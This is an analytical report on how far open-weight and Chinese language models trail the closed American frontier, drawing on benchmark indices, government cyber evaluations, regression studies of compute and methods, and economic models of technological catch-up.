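Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated backward-looking lags using a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than averages over time, which include the wait for the next release.

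Forward-looking averages have a different problem. They can understate the lag by leaving out gaps that have not closed yet. Suppose closed models set ten new records in January, and by November open-weight models have matched six of them, each after four months. Averaging only the closed gaps gives four months. But the other four gaps have already lasted ten months, so the true average is at least (6 × 4 + 4 × 10) ÷ 10, or 6.4 months. The bias is worst for recent records, since only quick followers have had time to match them. This can make the lag seem to shrink when it has not.

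Forecasts can include gaps that have not yet closed, but they depend on trends continuing. Looking backward, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It also projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it put at about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026.

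That forecast now looks too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, matched Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used, and Fable 5.1 has an ECI of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If K3.1 Pro's ECI is close to that, a Chinese model reached Mythos Preview's level more than four months earlier than forecast. However, the comparison is indirect, and Moonshot's previous model did much better on another Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

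### Epoch AI's results

To combine many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test together. A common form of the model is

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability needed to score 50%. The slope a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. With an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model with capability 8 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 69%. Because Epoch AI fits all the benchmarks together, it can compare models scored on different benchmarks.

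| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber abilities only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Epoch AI's central estimate in October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which includes the later figure. Epoch AI also changed its method. In October, it averaged the time between the two groups over a range of scores. In May, it averaged how far behind the best available open-weight model was on each day.

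Both calculations count a statistical tie as catching up, which shortens the measured lag. In the May version, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these refits. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central score raises the lag from four months to six. The tie rule can also make a model with few or noisy results look closer to the frontier than one with precise results.

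The gap in points suggests that the stricter figure is closer to the truth. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so points may not convert exactly into time, but four months looks low for an 8-point gap.

A model's score can also change between Epoch AI's tables. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 one, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. That revision of nearly six points is almost as large as the average gap, so lags measured for individual models are much less reliable than averages over many.

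### Chinese models and open-weight models

The seven-month Chinese lag and the three-month open-weight lag describe different groups. Until 2025 the leading open-weight models were mostly American. In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, on the ECI, so the open-weight lag briefly fell to zero. Chinese developers were further behind, and their average lag also includes the 14 months they took to pass GPT-4.

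A 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. Limiting the open-weight models to Chinese ones made little difference to the lag after July 2024 but made it notably longer before then.

By 2026 the best Chinese models usually had public weights, and most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are now close. They still differ, partly because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, which count only towards the Chinese lag. A company may also offer a model to customers before it releases the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so for that model the Chinese lag ends in October and the open-weight lag in November.

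The third difference is that some open-weight developers are not Chinese. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind. Releasing weights therefore does not by itself explain the size of a lag, and American open-weight developers are currently behind Chinese ones.

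### Public and private tests

The comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with wholly or partly private ones. It set score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level after a closed model had. This gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

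The most natural explanation is that developers of open-weight models train them to do well on public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Contamination in Qwen2.5 shows that this can happen. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks that leading American laboratories also have a better sense of which abilities matter to users, while public benchmarks are easier to train for.

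But the public and private tests also differ in other ways. All three tests classed as reasoning were private, for example, so a weakness in reasoning would look like an effect of the tests being private. Some private tests may also overstate the abilities of closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them through the companies' APIs. Both would exaggerate the lag measured on private tests. The real lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the public tests suggest, but eight to ten months could be too high.

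Kimi K3's results varied widely between benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, and it led a public ranking of AI-built web pages. On Artificial Analysis's main index, 58% of which is agent work and short programming tasks, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The lag was three times as long on the ECI, which covers a wider range. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

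These differences partly reflect what each developer is good at. A company that mainly wants a programming assistant can reasonably ignore FrontierMath, but a ranking of web pages is weak evidence of whether Chinese laboratories have caught up in all areas.

### Government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now test foreign models and publish the results. Both have private tests and experienced staff, which makes their results a useful check on developers' claims. However, CAISI has a stake in the outcome because it is a US agency judging foreign rivals of American companies. Outsiders also cannot repeat its private tests.

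CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its cyber abilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table shows why a single public test could have given a much smaller gap.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
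| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Public | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Developing attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The gap on PortBench, a test CAISI built, is more than six times the gap on SWE-Bench Verified. The secrecy of PortBench's questions cannot fully explain the larger gap, because GLM-5.2 also fell far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

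AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the same model and reached a similar result for cyber abilities. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. On the networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model can fail such a test because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and AISI could not always tell which.

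AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so four to seven months was a clear improvement. Two later results are less consistent with that improvement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

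The assessment of K3 compares it with the best models at the time, so it measures a gap in ability, not a lag in months. A follower can be five months behind and still do far worse than the frontier if the frontier has just made a large jump. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight developers have since matched part of it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could do this. Its research summary, *Open-weight models*, says the model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Matching a kind of ability is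 easier than matching a score, which may be why this lag is shorter than Barry's.

The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. This puts the lag at roughly four to five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

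### Sources of error and their direction

| Source of error | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|
| Followers report their own scores | Too short |
| Followers train towards public tests | Too short |
| The leader holds back its best models | Too short |
| Testers run open-weight models on faulty services | Too long |
| Testers try more closed models than open ones | Too long |

Self-reported scores distort the measured lag most when a follower compares them with independent scores for the leader. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies a lag of between three weeks and two months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which implies a lag of more than four months. When both sides report their own scores under favourable settings, some of the error cancels out.

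An open-weight model's score can depend on who hosts it, because anyone can run the model and some do it badly. People with private tests often use an outside service that promises not to keep their questions, and a small software fault there can lower the score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt Z.ai recommended.

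Comparing release dates understates a leader's lead if the leader waits longer than its followers to release finished models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a follower released its own model a month after training it, the lag between release dates would understate the lag between finished models by about six months. Epoch AI also leaves out models with too few public results, and these can include the strongest closed models.

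When the best scores from two groups are compared, the group with more models tested will tend to look better by chance. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a tester tries five closed models and two open ones that are all equally good. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 standard deviations above the true level, and the highest of the two will be 0.56 above it, so the closed group will seem to lead by 1.8 points. The closed group will also tend to appear to reach each score level too early, which makes the measured lag longer.

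These errors can't be added up, because nobody has measured most of them. For general ability, the errors that understate the lag seem to matter more, since the private tests and CAISI's results both suggest a longer lag than developers' own scores do. About six months is a reasonable central estimate for Chinese models in mid-2026. The lag on Raschka's index had fallen to two months when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, but that figure comes from a single index on the most favourable day.

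### France, South Korea, the Emirates and others

Epoch AI's tables include several models from the French company Mistral, which makes it possible to apply the same subtraction to them.

| Mistral model | Release | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 121.2 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months |
| Mistral Large 2, updated version | November 2024 | 128.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5 months |
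| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.2 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |

The middle figure shows how sensitive such calculations are to small differences in score. GPT-4o scored 128.4 in May 2024, a tenth of a point below Mistral Large 2. If that counted as a match, the lag would be six months. The first score also comes from a later version of the index than the other two. Still, Mistral was behind the leading Chinese developers by 2025. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.2, two points more than Mistral Medium 3 scored in May.

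The lag was similar for Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Medium. Mistral reported a score of 73.6% on the 2024 AIME nine months after OpenAI announced that o1 had scored 74.4%, or six months after OpenAI released the full o1 model. Both scores are self-reported, and the comparison covers only one test.

ECI scores show how far the United Arab Emirates trailed the frontier in points, but not in months. Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 103.5 in May 2023, about 22 points below GPT-4, which came out two months earlier. Epoch AI's tables have no scores for GPT-3 or the first GPT-3.5 models, so they do not show when the frontier passed Falcon's level. The test scores of K2-Think, the better-known Emirati model, are disputed, so any lag based on them is unreliable.

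None of the averages in this section gives a separate lag for South Korea, India or Japan. Calculating one would require running models such as LG's EXAONE or India's Sarvam 105B on the same tests, under the same conditions, as the frontier models of the previous year or two. The tests would also have to be in the right languages, since English tests could not show how Naver's HyperCLOVA compared with GPT-3.

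### Why a steady lag has more than one explanation

Researchers disagree about whether the open-weight lag is changing. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that it was holding steady at about six months. In the comparison on 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when R1 came out and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time to catch up halves with each era of AI development, from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. But the halving depends on which model they measure from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

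The gap in ability can change even when the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from data by the evaluation group METR that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

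A steady lag also says little about how fast techniques spread. In a simple model,

lag = shorter of (time for the technique to arrive, time to invent a substitute) + time to build the model

Two countries can have the same six-month lag even if new techniques reach one of them twelve times as fast. Suppose a technique reaches the first country after one month, where inventing a substitute would take a year. Chips are scarce there, so building a competitive model takes another five months. The technique takes a year to reach the second country, but good local researchers find their own version in four months and have enough chips to build the model in two more.

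Some evidence from China fits each explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. This fits the first explanation, although the figures show where the chips are, not who uses them. Moonshot's work on Muon and DeepSeek's on attention fit the second. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories build openly on one another's work, so a technique that one of them develops or learns soon spreads to the rest.

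The two explanations make different predictions. If the leading laboratories stopped revealing their methods, the first country would fall much further behind, while the second would hardly be affected. If both countries suddenly had plenty of chips, the first would gain more. Neither change has happened in isolation. American laboratories have become more secretive since 2023, but over the same years Chinese laboratories have gained experience and learned to distil their rivals' models, so a steady lag could result from several changes offsetting one another.

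## Statistical studies of shared and proprietary progress

A steady benchmark lag is consistent with several explanations of how techniques spread. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from computing power, how much from methods all developers share, and how much from advantages that have not yet spread beyond one developer.

### A regression on 809 models

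Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models. For each model they had its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They fitted this equation:

ln[y ÷ (1 − y)] = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which Mertens and colleagues use because scores rise more slowly near 0% and 100%.

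They estimate β at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other effect can be turned into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The last period has an effect of 0.692, so matching a late-2024 model's score in early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789)). The developer effects are all relative to a group of small developers. DeepSeek is an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as that group, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Models from the same developer also differ a good deal. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

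Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance and developer effects explained 14–18%. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they think used about 5,000 times as much compute. The extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual improvement, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

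Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer advantages contributed about equally. If these estimates are right, a laboratory cannot stay in the lead for long on secret methods alone, but it can use them to make small models that rivals would struggle to match at the same cost.

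### How well the estimates hold up

The compute figures are the weakest part of the study. Mertens and colleagues use the usual approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens, but seem to count all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. Counting only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token gives 10^24.5, about 18 times less. DeepSeek's score of 2.3 is therefore probably too low.

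This error also undermines a check on the frontier result. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the study relies on an outside website's estimate. To show that this didn't matter, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, leaving DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period. Compute then seems to explain about four-fifths of the improvement since Llama 2 70B. With the corrected figure for V3 and the same β, it explains about a quarter. Compute may well be the main driver of frontier progress, but 80–90% is far too precise an estimate of its share.

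The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The coefficients Mertens and colleagues publish for smaller samples imply very different factors.

| Sample | Models | β | Shared progress by the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
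| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold figures are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. In the full sample, all of the gain had appeared by the second period, which ended in mid-2024. Shared progress seems unlikely to have stopped then, so the period effects probably reflect other changes, such as in the kinds of models that developers were releasing.

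The ranking of developers is also unstable. None of the effects for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is statistically different from that of the small developers. Microsoft is 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but about 1.3 times as efficient among the larger models. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because 770 of the models come from only 211 base models.

Even a reliable developer effect would not isolate the effect of secret methods, because Mertens and colleagues include high-quality datasets and teacher models in what they call "secret sauce". A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets a better score with little compute of its own, and the regression does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Microsoft is a likely example. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models to show how far synthetic data can reduce the compute a model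 needs. A laboratory could therefore look highly inventive in this study because it had gained abilities from a rival's model.

The results are also limited because nearly all the analysis relies on MMLU-Pro, though a second test, of hard mathematics problems, gave similar overall results, with an 11-fold gain from shared progress. The data end in March 2025, two months after R1 came out, so they provide almost no evidence about the spread of reasoning methods.

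Other ways of measuring progress give much larger numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the most efficient model at each level, which benefits from shared progress, its developer's advantages and any distillation. The estimate therefore shows how little compute the best follower needs to catch up, not how fast methods spread to everyone.

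### Gains that grow with scale

Mertens and colleagues assume that shared progress multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define a technique's gain, f(C), as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match what the old technique achieves with compute C. If f is constant, every developer benefits equally, but if f rises with C, a published technique helps large laboratories more than small ones.

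The researchers first removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency over an LSTM, the design that was common before the Transformer, but the combined improvements delivered only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects overlap. Khatri's team found a similar overlap when it added and removed changes to reinforcement learning.

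Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy error level and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to about 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and far below the largest runs of that year, gives a 352-fold reduction in compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team estimates for 2012 to 2023.

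Google and DeepMind published both ideas, so other developers could use them without waiting for a leak or recreating them. But developers with more compute benefit more from a technique whose savings grow with scale. Suppose a technique cuts the compute a university needs ten-fold, and this saving doubles with every ten-fold increase in compute. A company with 100 times the university's compute would get a 40-fold saving from the same paper. The university would also find it hard to discover such a technique, because the technique's advantage would look modest in small tests.

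The large numbers are extrapolated from experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that this extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Not all gains grow with scale, either. Gundlach and colleagues found no such growth for an earlier change of optimizer, and in the Stanford tests Muon's advantage shrank as models got larger.

The experiments also left out data. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Its best guess is that software improvements of all kinds, including data and post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, and the two designs do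 not look different enough to explain that. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later found that algorithms improved efficiency only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stayed the same.

If data matters that much, papers and code contain less of what a developer needs to train a model than their influence on model architecture suggests. A developer trying to catch up usually has to build its own data, buy it, or get some of its benefit by training on another model's answers.

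### Can followers make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that followers probably cannot overcome a disadvantage of that size. They could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, but each closes the gap only if it helps the follower much more than it helps the leader.

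In Epoch AI's view, invention fails that test. Although scarcity pushes laboratories towards efficient designs such as DeepSeek's attention mechanism, finding out which ideas work takes many experiments, and leaders can afford more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. If some techniques work better at larger scale, the leaders gain more from those too.

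Leaders also copy followers, by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Of the three, distillation favors followers the most, but the saving is probably several-fold rather than ten-fold.

If copying spared followers most of the experiments, they should be able to spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

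| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not. About 40% of MiniMax's final training cost was for a video model. Without that model, final training's share of the company's total falls to about 12%, close to the shares at the other two companies. The 12% figure is too low, because the total still includes experiments for the video model. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, but it suggests that followers still spend heavily on experiments.

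R1 is the best counterexample to the argument. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A very rough guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If that guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 four months later with a tenth of the training compute, at least on tests such as the AIME. But reasoning was an unusually large and sudden improvement, and anyone with a good base model could get much of it. A follower can't count on a breakthrough like that every year. AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence against the argument, because the academic team that nearly matched it used about half as much compute, not a tenth.

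Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier about six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had expected a Chinese model to do so, according to Fortune. Moonshot itself placed K3 behind Claude Fable 5 overall, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that a talented team and good research had made up for much of Moonshot's lack of compute, according to The Decoder. Patel also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot's disadvantage may have been smaller than it appears.

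A short lag does not in itself show that a follower has overcome its lack of compute. Suppose two laboratories always have equally good software, and one has R times the compute of the other. If the leader's training compute grows by a factor of G each year and software improves by a factor of S, then

lag in years = log R ÷ log(G × S)

With R = 10, G = 4.8 and Epoch AI's best guess of S = 10, the lag is about seven months, which is also the average by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023. As S rises from 2 to 50, the lag falls from 12 months to five. A follower with a tenth of the compute can therefore stay within a year of the leader with no special advantage, because a year's progress at the frontier is equivalent to such a large increase in compute. Epoch AI's point is that the follower still does not catch up.

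### Chinese training compute

In Epoch AI's data on the ten largest training runs at each date, up to January 2025, training compute for leading language models grew 4.8-fold a year outside China. In China it had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021. At that rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere. Two years of 2.9-fold growth is a factor of 8.4, so the gap was already close to ten-fold.

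If both trends had continued, the gap would have widened by about two-thirds each year, and the lag should have lengthened. An alternative fit to the same data gives annual growth of 3.5-fold in China and 4.3-fold elsewhere, which would widen the gap by less than a quarter a year. The data are also poorly suited to testing whether compute explains capability, because Epoch AI had to infer the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much.

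Chinese developers' total computing power is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 NVIDIA H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Domestic chips add little so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

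American spending on computing is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 and finds that they are growing fourfold a year. If Chinese models stay about as close to American ones as they are now while the spending gap widens, that would be much better evidence of fast diffusion or strong Chinese research than the lag of any single model.

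### Formal models of catch-up

Economists have studied how poorer countries catch up with richer ones for decades, and their models help to show what a steady gap can and cannot reveal. In a simple version, the leader gains g points of capability a year. The follower gains h points a year from its own research, and it also closes the gap, G, at a rate d by learning from the leader. Each year, then,

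change in the gap = g − h − dG

When the gap is small, little spreads and the leader pulls away. When it is large, the follower has a lot to learn and catches up. The two forces balance at

G = (g − h) ÷ d

With g = 24, h = 12 and d = 1.5, the gap settles at 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 points, which the leader gains in four months, so the follower is four months behind. Halving d to 0.75 doubles the gap to 16 points, or eight months. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured d for AI training techniques, and it cannot be inferred from the gap alone, because many combinations of h and d give the same 8 points.

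| Follower's own research (h) | Rate of learning from the leader (d) | Settled gap | Time to catch up if the leader stops | Yearly growth of the gap if nothing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.5 | 8 points | 8.6 months | 20 points |
| 12 points | 1.5 | 8 points | 5.5 months | 12 points |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 8 points | 4.4 months | 4 points |

A benchmark comparison would show the same lag in all three cases, but secrecy would hurt the first follower five times as much as the third. The change would also be slow to appear. If laboratories suddenly became more secretive and d fell from 1.5 to 0.75, the gap in the middle case would grow from 8 points to only about 10.5 in the first six months. That increase of about 2.5 points is smaller than the revision Epoch AI once made to a single model's score.

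The catch-up times come from a formula in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements to pause AI development:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG ÷ h) ÷ d

Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the follower relies more on its own research. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the paper's fuller model, where research speeds up over time, these assumptions imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. That share is derived from the assumed 12 months, which is another group's judgement, rather than measured. In the simple version, changing only the initial lag gives a share of 58% for eight months and 94% for four.

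Some studies have looked for statistical evidence that developers learn from their rivals. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail their competitors. The spread of techniques would produce this pattern, but so would developers putting more effort into their weak categories. Chance could also contribute, since a developer with an unluckily low score in one category will tend to do better there next time.

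*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares periods when people had immediate access to the best solution so far with periods when they did not. People set about 2.3 times as many records in the open periods. This supports the idea that disclosure speeds up progress, but the number of records does not measure d, because many records may be tiny improvements on someone else's entry.

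The size of the measured gap also depends on the scale used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap eventually closes even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. Suppose the follower always makes twice as many errors as the leader. When their error rates are 40% and 20%, the gap is 20 points, but when they are 2% and 1%, it is one point. An analyst who estimated d from the percentage scores would find rapid diffusion even though none had occurred.

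The simple model also optimistically assumes that a follower learns more the further behind it is. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this assumption with one in which followers struggle to use technology far ahead of their own. Under the second assumption, the growth a country can get from copying has a ceiling, c. If the country's growth rate without copying plus c is lower than the leader's growth rate, it falls further and further behind.

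They tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favoured the second. Under that version, 27 countries had too little schooling to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. National productivity is very different from AI training, but a similar threshold seems plausible for laboratories. Researchers in a country with no large computing cluster can download DeepSeek's papers as easily as researchers in France or South Korea, but they would have far less use for them.
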